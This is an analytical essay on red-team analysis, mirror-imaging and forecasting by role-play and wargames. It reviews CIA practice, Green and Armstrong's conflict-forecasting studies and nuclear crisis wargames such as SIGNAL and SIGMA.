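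Red team members try to react to events as the target would in the target's circumstances. To help, they write down first-person questions the target might ask, such as "How would I interpret the information reaching me?", "What would worry me personally?" and "Whose opinion would I want?" For India in April 1998, a team might have asked what the party's voters would think if the government fell again before keeping its promises.

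Next, the team drafts papers the target might write or receive, such as a memo from an adviser recommending a course of action to the prime minister. The more closely these papers follow the target's personal and cultural norms, the more likely they are to offer something the ordinary analysis lacks. The team leaves out the usual caveats and rarely seeks agreement from other experts.

CIA presents the red team's output as a way to provoke thought and challenge the accepted view of how an adversary thinks. But in its primer, CIA also tells teams to predict what the target will do based on the target's character and culture, rather than list everything the target might do. The reader therefore gets a vivid forecast with no probability or qualifications, and could easily mistake a neglected possibility for a likely one.

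### When the team doesn't know enough

The CIA acknowledges in the primer that a team without a sophisticated understanding of the target's culture and history cannot think like the target. It adds that analysts can never fully escape their own outlook, but the technique can at least stop them from mirror-imaging unconsciously. Even this is doubtful if the team knows too little about the target.

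Two hypothetical teams write memos to the Indian prime minister in April 1998. The first knows how much his party still resents that its earlier government lasted only 13 days, and it recommends a nuclear test within weeks. The second knows mainly that India wants foreign investment and backed down from testing in 1995, so it advises him to wait because a test would bring sanctions and frighten investors. The second memo is the standard American analysis rewritten in the first person. It adds no facts about India, but it may be more persuasive than the original because it sounds Indian and omits the caveats.

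A red team can also replace its own outlook with a stereotype of the adversary. Kent describes an intelligence service that set up an imitation Kremlin staff, including some real former Communists. The members soon became skilled at Marxist argument, but Kent wrote that Stalin or Khrushchev "would not have given the time of day" to their impeccable Marxist solutions to Soviet problems. They knew the ideology but not how Soviet leaders used it. Kent disliked red teams and was defending an office that did without them, so his example may not be typical.

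It also irritated him when critics said his analysts should have looked at the world through Soviet eyes. He considered this the first rule of the job and compared the advice to telling a pastry cook about flour. That is a problem for anyone who sees the advice as a remedy, because the people who got Cuba wrong believed they were already following it. Smith agrees that knowing about mental traps is not enough, but concludes that analysts need structured techniques, beginning with a check of their assumptions. That check might at least have prompted someone to ask how Moscow would know what Americans felt about Castro.

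Better experts should help, but they can still misjudge a country they know well. Davis describes a senior political analyst who judged in August 1978 that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a "pre-revolutionary" situation. Five months later, revolution drove the shah from power. The analyst had worked on Iran for more than twenty years, spoke Farsi and had visited the country several times, which is much of what a manager would look for when choosing a red team. In what Davis calls the "paradox of expertise", people who understand well how a country normally works find it especially hard to accept signs that it has stopped working that way.

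Security teams face a similar problem when they imitate attackers. According to *Red Team Methodology*, a team may be able to model one adversary but not another, and even a capable team may not use the adversary's full range of behaviour. A client can check how accurately a team imitates an attacker only if that attacker is specified, so a client who hires a red team because nobody understands the attacker is poorly placed to judge the team's performance.

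Knowing little about an attacker does less harm when the aim is to find a vulnerability. The Mind Collection's *Red Team Analysis* retells an anecdote about a sign warning the public of thieves. People who read it checked their wallets, which showed any watching thief where they kept them. Someone can discover this flaw by imagining being a thief near the sign, without knowing about a particular thief's upbringing or debts.

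### Whether structured techniques improve accuracy

American agencies adopted structured techniques more widely after their mistaken judgments about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. They had little evidence that the techniques worked. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a review for the research organisation RAND, found only a few relevant studies, with mixed results:

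| Study | Technique | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Military Intelligence College, 2000 | Structured hypothesis testing | Accuracy improved markedly in one experiment and hardly at all in another |
| Mitre Corporation, 2004 | Analysis of competing hypotheses | Less confirmation bias, but only among people without an intelligence background |
| Philip Tetlock, 2005 | Developing scenarios | Predictions became less accurate in two experiments |

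In an analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts list the possible explanations and look for evidence against each one. Confirmation bias is the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. The result for scenarios is a reason not to treat a vivid scenario as a forecast, though not necessarily a reason to abandon scenarios, since agencies use them to prepare officials for several possible futures rather than to pick the right one.

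Artner and colleagues also read 63 intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014. They describe 18 as visibly using a structured technique, even if only in a box or an appendix. Those papers generally considered a wider range of outcomes, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue. The reviewers did not check which papers turned out to be right, and the agencies' own evaluation programmes did not try to measure accuracy either.

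One of the papers presented scenarios from a foreign government's point of view. Artner and colleagues could not tell whether the agencies had information that that government was considering the scenarios or whether American analysts had imagined them. A policymaker reading the paper would presumably have had the same difficulty, although the two possibilities deserve very different levels of confidence.

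Chang, Berdini and colleagues (2018), in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence*, make the more basic criticism that designers of these techniques usually treat a bias as an error in one direction, although many biases have an opposite. A procedure that makes analysts less overconfident can leave them underconfident, and nobody will notice unless someone measures both. Mirror-imaging has an opposite too. An analyst can overcorrect for it by deciding that criminals don't much care about prison. Chang and colleagues also argue that breaking a problem into many small judgments could add random error instead of removing it.

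A trial with working analysts gave some support to these doubts. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami's *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018) compared analysts who had just learned to analyse competing hypotheses with untrained analysts from the same cohort. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probability estimates were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then averaging them across analysts, helped far more, cutting the mean absolute error by 61%.

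None of these studies tested Red Team Analysis, so the case for it as a forecasting method rests on the plausible idea that a technique designed to counter mirror-imaging will do so. The psychology experiments give some reason to doubt this, since people who tried to take another person's perspective could become less egocentric without becoming more accurate. A fair test would give two groups of analysts the same file on a past decision, have one group write as the adversary, and score both groups' probabilities against what happened.

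### Playing the dissenter and meaning it

Red Team Analysis also depends on colleagues taking the result seriously when they know that the analysts who wrote it were playing a part. The closest evidence comes from research on devil's advocates, people assigned to argue against their group's view. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that a sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking in a group than any of three versions of a devil's advocate. In a related experiment published the same year, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

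One likely reason is that a group feels it has dealt with an objection once somebody has argued it as an exercise. Members also have less reason to wonder what the objector has noticed, because they know he was told to object. Artner and colleagues report the same danger from academic studies, in which devil's advocacy sometimes increased confidence in the favoured hypothesis.

A red team differs somewhat from a devil's advocate because its members start from the adversary's position and may end up agreeing with the official view. Nemeth's experiments also measured how people thought, not how well they predicted a government's decisions. Still, they suggest that when an analyst has real doubts, the manager should let that analyst write the dissenting paper instead of assigning it to someone else. Even then, colleagues may not listen. McCone sincerely dissented over Cuba while he ran the agency,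 but the estimate still went against him.

### Failures get the attention

The Cuba and India cases show how mirror-imaging can happen, but not how often it misleads analysts. Investigators study such cases because something went badly wrong. Davis points out that the public hears little when analysts fail to foresee good news, such as the collapse of the East German government. It hears even less when they are right. Kent wrote that his system produced 50 to 80 national estimates a year and that hundreds had correctly predicted how another government would behave. He was not a neutral judge, but analysts can have a good record overall even if there is a scandal every few years.

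The Indian case also includes less noticed successes. Burr (2013) describes how analysts in 1995 detected signs of test preparations in satellite photographs that were "as clear as mud". Jeremiah believed that the resulting protests probably prevented a test, which left nothing dramatic to investigate. In May 1998, the agencies that had missed India's tests correctly warned that Pakistan would probably respond with its own.

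Suppose that in 200 hypothetical cases analysts assume a foreign leader will avoid a high-stakes gamble, and in 190 of them he does. Investigators examine the ten failures and find the same assumption behind every one. They conclude that it is dangerous, although it was right 95% of the time. The agency then introduces red teams, which foresee five of the ten gambles but also predict 30 that never happen. The forecasts become less accurate, with the number of wrong ones rising from 10 to 35, but the change may still be worthwhile if a missed gamble means nuclear missiles and a false alarm means a few wasted meetings.

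To calculate real figures, researchers would need a representative set of cases, including those in which analysts correctly assumed that the other side reasoned as they did. Fritz Ermarth, a former chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, wrote in the foreword to Cooper's *Curing Analytic Pathologies* (2005) that there was no adequate collection of case studies covering both successes and failures.

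## Predicting an opponent's decision by thinking in role and by acting it out

Two business school forecasting researchers, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, ran the most direct test of whether imagining yourself in an opponent's position helps you predict their decisions. They compared ways of predicting what the parties to a real conflict would decide. In role thinking, a person working alone imagines being in a party's position and makes a prediction. In simulated interaction, people play the parties and negotiate or respond to one another, and their decision becomes the forecast. Role thinkers did barely better than chance, while students who acted out the same conflicts were right about twice as often as the role thinkers.

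*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) opens with a story about the electricity company Contact Energy. After the New Zealand government split up its state-owned generator, Contact's executives acted out how the managers of competing companies would trade. The players' behaviour was so different from what the executives expected of competitors that the company ignored the exercise. One of its managers later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future". This is a single anecdote from a researcher who favours the method, but it illustrates his claim that people in a role may do things they would not have predicted.

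### Real disputes in disguise

For each test, the researchers described a real conflict up to the point where somebody had to make a decision, then listed three to six possible decisions. They usually changed the names but kept the substance. Forecasters chose the decision they thought most likely, and the researchers counted how often it matched the actual one. If a forecaster correctly identified the conflict, the researchers discarded that answer. Someone picking at random would have been right about 28% of the time.

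Green used six conflicts in 2002 and added three for *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005). Most were fairly ordinary. In one, American football players demanded 55% of their clubs' revenue, and in another, an appliance maker wanted to sell its products through a supermarket chain.

He also invited forecasts from specialists in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. He wrote to 558 addresses and received usable forecasts from 21 game theorists. For the new conflicts, he chose kinds that game theorists had tried to predict, in case the first set had been unfair to them.

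### A nurses' strike, acted out 22 times

In one of the conflicts, nurses went on strike because management had offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had already given to intensive care nurses and junior doctors. A government agency then appointed a mediator. After the two sides had settled, some of the nurses' negotiators acted out the dispute using Green's written material, and their chief negotiator considered the material fair and accurate.

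Green recruited 110 people, nearly all students, to play the dispute in groups of five, each with two managers, two union representatives and a mediator. He asked most participants which side they would tend to identify with in a pay dispute, assigned their roles accordingly, and made the more undecided ones mediators.

Each player first read a sheet describing only their own role, and Green told the players to stay in that role until the end. They then read the description of the dispute. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, recommends this order because people interpret the facts differently once they have a role. The players also saw the list of possible outcomes and knew they would have to match their group's decision to one of them.

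The role players put on name badges, introduced themselves in character and arranged a first meeting. They could improvise and talk privately as long as they stayed true to the description. The mediators waited elsewhere. If the two sides had not agreed within 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help, a rule modelled on New Zealand's new employment law.

Most groups took 45 minutes to an hour. At the end, each player wrote down what the group had decided or, if time had run out, what he or she thought it would have decided. Green treated each group's answer as one forecast.

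The real dispute ended in a compromise, and 18 of the 22 groups (82%) gave that answer. Among people who only read the material and made a prediction, 68% were right, compared with half of the 14 game theorists. Two of the groups were made up of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. Neither had reached an agreement after an hour and a half, but both correctly said a compromise would have followed. Under Green's rules those answers counted, although they were predictions made after negotiating rather than decisions.

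### How often each method was right

| Study | Method and forecasters | Forecasts | Conflicts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, 2002 | Own judgment, mostly novices | 207 | 6 | 28% |
| | Game theorists | 99 | 6 | 37% |
| | Simulated interaction, mostly students | 158 | 6 | 64% |
| Green, 2005 | Own judgment, novices | 354 | 8 | 31% |
| | Game theorists | 101 | 8 | 31% |
| | Simulated interaction, mostly students | 105 | 8 | 62% |
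| Expertise study, 2007 | Own judgment, experts | 106 | 8 | About one in three |
| Role thinking study, 2011 | Role thinking, naval postgraduates | 101 | 9 | 31% |
| | Role thinking, students | 107 | 9 | 33% |
| | Simulated interaction, novices | Not given | 9 | 60% |

The percentages are averages across conflicts. The rows are not ten independent tests, because the later studies reused conflicts and many forecasts from the earlier ones. The 2002 figures include a drug company's decision that involved no dealings with an opponent. Without that case, the game theorists' rate falls from 37% to 28%, the same as guessing at random.

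In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) gave nine conflicts to 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they treated as experts, and to 103 students of organisational behaviour. According to a 2014 blog review, also titled *Role Thinking*, participants read about the situation and all the roles, said which decision each party would prefer, and judged how likely the party was to get it. The naval group was right 31% of the time and the other students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. People who were not advised to think in role had scored 31% on eight similar conflicts.

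Knowing more about conflicts didn't help much either, according to Green and Armstrong's *The Ombudsman* (2007), which compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (posted online in 2021), experts who relied on their own judgment were right about a third of the time. Those who used structured analogies (listing similar past conflicts and working out what their outcomes imply) were right 45% of the time. Game theorists with less than five years' experience did slightly better than more experienced ones, at 38% against 29%. *Comment*, a published reply to *The Ombudsman*, calls the experts' poor results unsurprising because Philip Tetlock had already found frequent errors in thousands of forecasts by political experts.

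Most people don't expect these results. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, conflict managers and others how accurate each method would be. The median guesses were 30% for novices using their own judgment, 40% for simulated interaction and 50% for game theorists.

### What the other side's replies add

Armstrong's explanation is that a conflict unfolds through a series of actions and reactions. Suppose an analyst has to predict how a union will answer an offer, how management will answer the union, and so on for four replies. If she has an 80% chance of getting each reply right, her chance of getting all four right is 0.8⁴, or 41%. In a simulation, the other players make the replies, so nobody has to predict them. A player who expected the union to give in will find out within minutes if it doesn't.

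The supermarket case may illustrate this. Philco, the appliance maker, proposed letting shoppers use their till receipts to get a discount on monthly appliance payments, with Philco and the supermarket sharing the cost. In one set of tests, only 3% of those who read about the plan and gave an opinion predicted that the supermarket would accept. When students acted out the negotiation, the supermarket's side accepted in 75% of the groups, as the real chain had.

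The role-players might have done better only because they had more information about the parties. To test this, Armstrong gave the role descriptions to 48 pairs of people, who discussed either the supermarket plan or a Dutch artists' protest from the decision makers' point of view and then predicted the outcome. Their predictions were almost identical to those of pairs who had not seen the descriptions. In those two conflicts, at least, reading about the roles and discussing them was not enough to match the role-players' accuracy.

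The 2014 review objects that the role thinkers worked alone while the role-players worked in groups. Green and Armstrong assumed that groups of role thinkers would do no better, but they didn't test this on the nine conflicts. Armstrong's 48 pairs are some evidence for the assumption, and so are the game theorists, because pooling their opinions did little to help. Their most common answer was right in only three of eight conflicts, while the most common decision among the simulations was right in seven.

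Talking to people on one's own side may also change a decision. In the drug company case, American regulators had advised Upjohn to withdraw a drug called Panalba. Armstrong had 83 groups play the company's board, with no regulators in the room. None withdrew the drug, and 76% decided to keep marketing it and fight a ban, as Upjohn did. Among people asked to predict the company's decision, 34% expected it to fight. In another researcher's version, 44 people imagined being absent board members who had to send in a vote, and 39% voted to withdraw the drug. No board that met in that experiment chose withdrawal.

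A participant who imagines being an absent board member does much the same thing as an analyst who imagines being in a gang. The participant may choose what they would find acceptable on their own, with no colleagues to please or persuade. But game theorists got 84% of their Panalba forecasts right, a higher share than the simulated boards did. Green suggests that game theory works better when decision makers pursue their own interests without dealing directly with an opponent.

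### Many forecasts, few conflicts

The 105 simulations in the 2005 study covered only eight conflicts. Groups that act out the same conflict share its description, its list of options and its one real outcome. Running another hundred groups on the nurses' strike would measure more precisely how students settle that strike, but it wouldn't show how well they would predict a different conflict.

| Conflict | Guessing | Novices' judgment | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
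|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Football players demand a share of revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Philco's supermarket plan | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Managers choose whether to buy steel plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria dispute river water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
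| Nurses' strike | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |

The role thinking study used nine equally weighted conflicts, so each one contributes a ninth of the average. If groups went from always right to always wrong on one conflict, the average would fall by 11 percentage points, for example from 60% to 49%. An average of 49% would still be well above guessing, but the drop is large for one case.

Based on the table, the 95% margin of error around the 62% average would be about 9 points if the 105 simulations were independent. Treating the eight conflicts as the sample instead gives a margin of about 17 points, so the average for similar conflicts could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 79%.

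Simulated interaction's advantage over the other methods is better supported than the 62% figure. It beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would happen by chance once in 256 times if each method were equally likely to come out ahead in any one conflict. In the later study, it beat role thinking in all nine conflicts, which would happen by chance once in 512 times. These calculations assume that the conflicts are a fair sample of those that people want to predict.

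The small numbers matter even more for anyone who needs a probability. Armstrong suggests running about ten sessions and treating the share that end in a decision as the probability of that decision. If four out of five sessions ended in a strike, the chance of a strike would be 80%. But if six out of ten sessions end in a strike, the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 88%, and that doesn't account for any mistake in the description. Checking whether events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time would take far more than nine conflicts.

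### Choosing the conflicts and the answers

The individual cases suggest that people who use their own judgment about conflicts are not just guessing, although the averages make it look that way. On the conflicts involving the artists, the football players and the supermarket, novices did much worse than random guessing, so many of them must have shared the same wrong expectation. On the other five conflicts, novices averaged 43%, compared with 30% for guessing. Simulated interaction averaged 66% on those five, so its lead over novices was 23 points, compared with 31 points across all eight.

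Leaving out three cases shows how much the choice of conflicts matters, though it isn't a proper test because the cases were dropped after seeing the results. Armstrong acknowledges that researchers may pick past conflicts because their outcomes would surprise an expert. That would make ordinary judgment look worse than it usually is, as a collection of intelligence failures does.

Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, looked for this bias in the six original conflicts. Compared with ordinary judgment, role-playing cut the share of wrong forecasts by 48% in the three easiest cases and by 50% in the three hardest. This suggests its advantage wasn't limited to surprising cases. But halving the errors helps less where judgment is already good, since it raises a 30% hit rate to 65% but a 90% hit rate only to 95%.

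The lists of options made the task easier than real forecasting. In 2005 Green reported that, except for the football and nurses' disputes, the lists had been written after the conflicts ended, so the writer could make sure the real outcome was included. An analyst who lists a hospital, a bank, a town council and a freight company as a gang's possible targets may leave out the real one, such as a school. Forecasters chose from the lists whichever method they used, so this probably affects the absolute hit rates more than the comparison between methods.

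Sometimes the right answer was also debatable. Green asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10, with 10 for a perfect match. For three of the eight conflicts, no option got a median rating of 10. One rater described the compromise option in the nurses' dispute as literally correct but "wishy-washy". Forecasts from simulated interaction were still rated more useful, averaging 6.6, compared with 4.3 for the game theorists' forecasts and 4.1 for random choices.

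Forecasting before the outcome is known avoids some of these problems. Armstrong did this with the football dispute, using press reports from February 1982, before negotiations had begun. Six of the ten simulations led to a strike, while only 27% of the people giving opinions predicted one. The players did go on strike. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one conflict.

### Advocates testing their own method

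Armstrong had been promoting role-playing as a forecasting method since the 1980s, and 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts in Green's 2002 paper came from studies by Armstrong and his colleagues. He also told Green, with the journal editor's agreement, that the paper would be accepted if Green responded reasonably to reviewers' substantive objections. Armstrong feared that reviewers would otherwise reject it for challenging established beliefs. He disclosed all this, but the arrangement made peer review a weaker check than usual.

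He also accepted that researchers who expect a particular result can influence participants without meaning to. But he thought the design mostly favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered, could take as long as they liked and knew Green would publish their names. Some of the student role-players complained that they had too little time.

The comparison with game theory is less conclusive than it looks, because Green found no evidence that the theorists had built formal models of the conflicts. He tested how well game theorists predict, usually after less than an hour's work, rather than how well the theory can predict. Participants were also not randomly assigned across all the methods. For example, the role thinkers took part years after many of the simulations that Green and Armstrong compared them with.

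Armstrong called for someone who believed in game theory to repeat or extend the studies. Other researchers have since tested related methods on questions such as how large construction projects will turn out, but nobody seems to have independently repeated the main comparison on a new set of conflicts. So the finding that acting out a conflict predicts decisions better than thinking about it is promising but rests largely on two people's work. The poor result for role thinking has more independent support, since Eyal, Steffel and Epley also found that telling people to imagine another person's perspective didn't make them more accurate.

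### Opponents who don't negotiate

The conflict closest to an attack was between Syria and Iraq. Syria dammed the Euphrates in 1975 and began filling the reservoir, which reduced the flow of water to Iraq. Both countries sent troops to the border, and Iraq threatened to bomb the dam. Nine of the ten simulations ended with Syria releasing more water, as it did in reality. Even in this case, the enemies were governments with known demands, and Saudi Arabia had called them together for talks.

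Simulated interaction might be useful after a ransomware gang has locked a hospital's files, because the gang then negotiates with the hospital. Managers could have several groups play the two sides to see whether refusing the first demand tends to bring the price down. But the gang chooses its target before any negotiation, so a simulation of that choice would lack the replies that Armstrong thinks give the method its advantage.

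A simulation could still include the gang's internal discussions. Panalba offers some support for this, because the simulated boards predicted Upjohn's decision well without an opponent present. But that is one case, and the players knew what the company sold, what the regulators wanted and which five decisions were possible. The game theorists also did better just by thinking about it.

The written description is a more serious obstacle. Armstrong wants it to cover each party's goals, current position, past relationships and expectations. Green estimated that preparing one might take an experienced person a week, while running ten simulations would add the equivalent of only about ten hours of expert time. For a secret attacker, much of the necessary information may be missing or deliberately false, a problem that the 2014 review also raises for conflicts still in progress. If the analyst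 fills the gaps with her own assumptions, ten groups can act them out and reach the same wrong decision. Their agreement would look like strong evidence, even though all ten groups relied on the same assumptions.

Casting could cause trouble too. Armstrong doesn't know whether players should do what they themselves would do in the situation or what they think the real person would do. He advises trying both and having less confidence if the results differ. The two approaches probably differ little when a student plays a nurse who wants a pay rise, but they may differ a lot when the role is a criminal who has already accepted the risk of prison.

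Attackers and defenders respond to each other without talking, as when a hospital tightens its login security and a gang looks for another way in. Role-players could act out such moves, but none of the conflicts Green and Armstrong studied involved them.

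## Who plays the enemy in a wargame, and what the result can show

Wargames let attackers and defenders respond to each other with moves instead of words. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist who designs such games, told Stanford University's Hoover Institution that a wargame has human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. Someone has to choose these, and the choices can determine, before play begins, much of what the enemy will do.

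### How a designer can end up deciding for the enemy

Suppose a hospital hires a consultant to run a wargame about ransomware. The hospital's managers play the defenders, whom military gamers call Blue, and a network engineer leads the attackers, called Red. The engineer knows how intrusions work and takes pride in doing them well, so his team spends three weeks of game time on an elegant break-in. A real gang might have bought a stolen password instead.

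In the briefing, the consultant tells Red what the gang knows and wants. If she writes that the gang has decided to attack the hospital, the players can't discover that it would have preferred to attack the town council. Her rules also determine which moves are available and what Red gives up to make them, so Red can't bribe anyone if she forgets to include bribery.

The rules also supply most of the technical facts. Downes-Martin (2009), in *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*, notes that physical effects, such as a weapon's chance of destroying its target, are inputs to a wargame, not results. In the hospital's game, the consultant estimated the chance that a nurse opens a forged email. If Red keeps getting in by email, that result reflects her estimate, and the managers have learned nothing new about their nurses.

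Players also respond to the scoring. If Red gets a point for each locked computer, it will lock thousands, whereas a gang that wants a quick payment might lock only the few the hospital can't do without. Downes-Martin, then a professor at the US Naval War College, gives the example of a game meant to study how leaders de-escalate a war, in which players can win only by escalating. He adds that players have goals the designer never set, such as pleasing their boss or proving that their own service's favourite weapon is best.

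In a seminar game, a common type of strategic wargame, the teams describe their moves in words and an umpire or control team decides what happens. *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap* (Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2020) says that umpires also introduce events that fit the purpose of the game. This gives them power over Red even when its players choose freely. If the gang threatens to publish patient records and the umpire rules that the public doesn't care, Red will probably drop the threat. The hospital may then conclude that gangs gain little from publishing records, but that was only the umpire's opinion.

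*Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), written by a working group of experienced gamers, recommends limiting such problems by making sure that Blue can lose and that the game's sponsor does not play Blue or umpire. It would let the sponsor play Red. This gives the sponsor a reason to look for weaknesses in the plan, but the enemy may then think like the sponsor.

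### Students, officers and experts on the enemy

Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006), in *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*, tested how much the choice of players can matter. They gave the same counterterrorism decision to military officers and to students at an American public university. More than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, compared with fewer than 10% of the officers. The officers were also more inclined to accept an option that was good enough, while the students tended to look for the best one. Mintz and colleagues concluded that using students to play national security policymakers may bias the results.

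The experiment shows that the two groups differed, but not which made the better decision. No one played a terrorist, either. Officers are probably more like the officials who would handle such a crisis than students are, but that doesn't make them more like a criminal gang. People whose profession favours action may give the enemy the same preference when they play Red.

Later evidence is more mixed. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) cite work by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer that found little quantitative evidence of a gap between elites and other people. In their own online game about nuclear weapons, games with more players who worked in national security were not significantly more likely to involve a nuclear attack, though they were more likely to involve the largest weapons. A security job is a loose measure of expertise, so this doesn't settle how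 cabinet ministers would play. The students who acted out Green and Armstrong's conflicts did well, though they had little in common with the real parties.

Someone who knows the enemy could play Red instead, but Downes-Martin thinks there are too few such people. Expatriates often have a political agenda and may know little about how their country's leaders make military decisions. He asks how many disgruntled Americans are experts on American political and military culture. Citizens who have studied the enemy and can get a security clearance are rare, and the organisers can only assume that these citizens interpret the enemy accurately.

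His solution is to have the sponsor ask how Blue copes with what Red is *able* to do. Red's players can then ignore culture and be as dangerous as their equipment allows, so mirror-imaging does no harm. The engineer becomes a good choice for the hospital's game, since the managers will see what a skilled intruder could do to them. But they can't treat the engineer's moves as a forecast of what a gang would choose.

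### Whether players would do the same in reality

Downes-Martin has a more basic objection to reading a game as a forecast. He cites research suggesting that people are unaware of what motivates them, so even an introspective person can't reliably say how they would have behaved with different information. Players in a game about a future war have to imagine themselves in different circumstances and then decide, so he concludes that their decisions are not a reliable guide to what they would do in the real situation. They are an even worse guide to what a foreign leader would do, because the person is different as well as the information.

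This is more convincing for people who only say what they would do than for people who have to act. A player facing a stubborn opponent may make a choice he would never have predicted, which is the main attraction of simulated interaction. Still, most of the conflicts in those studies concerned familiar matters such as pay and discounts. A player who orders a nuclear strike doesn't face its consequences, and nobody has experience of a real nuclear war to draw on.

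Players' inexperience is a problem in wargames about any new technology. Downes-Martin recalls a game in which several players claimed world-class expertise in 20 or more novel concepts. When almost nobody understands a concept, he argues, the sponsor learns how novices would struggle with it but little about how experts would use it. A game about criminals using a new AI tool would have the same weakness, unless the criminals were also novices.

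He also describes a single game as one path through an enormous number of possible decisions, so it can provide evidence against a plan but never for it. Even evidence against a plan can mislead. If a defence fails only because the umpire made an unrealistic ruling, the game hasn't shown that the defence is weak.

Downes-Martin would record what players did and also have them explain how they interpreted the information, which options they rejected and why. He would then compare what Red intended with what Blue thought Red intended. Blue's players come from the side they play, so their misreadings of an enemy are informative even if this particular enemy isn't realistic. Red's reading of Blue is more doubtful as evidence, since Red's players usually come from Blue's side too.

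### What hundreds of games can show

Other researchers avoid the objection by playing the same game many times and changing only one thing. Suppose the consultant runs the hospital's game 100 times and gives half of the Red teams, chosen at random, an AI model. If nothing else differs and those teams break in more often, the AI caused the difference. An experiment that supports such a conclusion has internal validity. External validity is whether the conclusion also holds outside the experiment, for real gangs attacking real hospitals.

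Lakkaraju and colleagues say they aim to find out how behaviour changes when conditions change, rather than to predict behaviour. They argue that the results can be internally valid even if players don't act as they would in the real world, because the researchers are comparing two versions of the same game.

They helped to develop SIGNAL, the online game that Reddie and Goldblum used. Three players each run an imaginary country known only by a colour, and two of them have nuclear weapons. They compete for points over five rounds by building towns and bases, gathering resources and holding territory. Fixed rules replace the umpire. Reddie and Goldblum wanted to know whether having smaller, more specialised nuclear weapons makes nuclear war more likely. In 209 games the two nuclear players had only large weapons, and in 216 they also had low-yield weapons and weapons that disable electronics.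 The researchers also described similar crises to 208 people in a survey and asked what they would advise their leader to do. The percentages below follow from the regression results.

| Measure | Large weapons only | With smaller weapons too |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which someone used a nuclear weapon | 73% | 73% |
| The same, leaving out the final round | 61% | 66% |
| Survey respondents who recommended nuclear use | 33% | 64% |
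| Survey respondents who ranked it as their first choice | 9% | 15% |

The comparison between the two columns could be informative if the extra weapons affect players and governments in the same way. But the 73% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often nuclear states would use their weapons in a crisis.

The answer depends on the method. In the survey, the extra weapons multiplied the odds of recommending nuclear use by almost four. In the game they made no detectable difference, with a 95% interval from a fall in the odds of about a third to a rise of a little over half. The two results are too far apart to be explained by chance. Both experiments may be internally valid, but they can't both give the right answer for governments, and no recent nuclear war exists to check them against. Even within the survey, the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted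 only first choices.

The final round shows how much the rewards can matter. Players knew when the game would end, so they could attack in the last round without fear of later retaliation. In roughly one in ten games, players launched nuclear attacks only in that round. An analyst who didn't know about the fixed ending might have concluded that the players were simply aggressive.

The two nuclear players in SIGNAL also have the same weapons and the same ways to win, so the game can't show what happens when a player misjudges an enemy who wants something different.

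In the International Crisis Wargame, nobody plays the enemy. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, divided 580 players into 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a country in a crisis with an equally strong nuclear rival. Some teams could hack the rival's nuclear command system, some learned that their own was vulnerable, some had both conditions and some neither. The researchers found no immediate incentive for vulnerable teams to use their nuclear weapons before losing them, although many scholars had warned of such pressure. The ability to hack was more dangerous, because it made teams overconfident and more willing to attack the rival's nuclear forces. Vulnerable teams tended to protect themselves by giving lower commanders or automated systems authority to launch the weapons, which raises the risk of an accident.

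Schneider's *International Crisis Stability War Game* describes the game as one-sided, with two separate moves and no umpire's rulings. The designers scripted the rival, which never responds to the teams. This is a sensible choice for studying how cabinets react, because every team faces the same enemy. But adding more teams would not show what the rival would do.

Schneider and colleagues argue that games may have more external validity than surveys, because players spend hours in a detailed scenario and decide in groups, as governments do. A reviewer for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, made the fair objection to this kind of argument that a game can be more lifelike than a survey and still not lifelike enough to support conclusions about the real world.

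### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

Between 1962 and 1967 the Pentagon ran ten wargames, code-named SIGMA, about the conflict in Southeast Asia. One speaker in *To War or Not to War* (2024), the Hoover Institution's public discussion of the games, called their accuracy "almost clairvoyant". But according to PolicyEd, Hoover's educational site, wargames do not predict what will happen in a conflict.

One of the best-known games took place from 6 to 9 April 1964, before the United States began its sustained bombing of North Vietnam. The archive entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* lists three teams of about 15 players and "free adjudication", meaning the umpires relied on their judgment instead of fixed rules. Harold Ford, who played in the game, describes the result in the CIA's history of its part in Vietnam policy. Blue escalated the war to make North Vietnam stop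 supporting the rebels in the South. Red refused to give in and sent more troops south. Blue then had to choose between a much larger war, which might bring in China, and a humiliating retreat.

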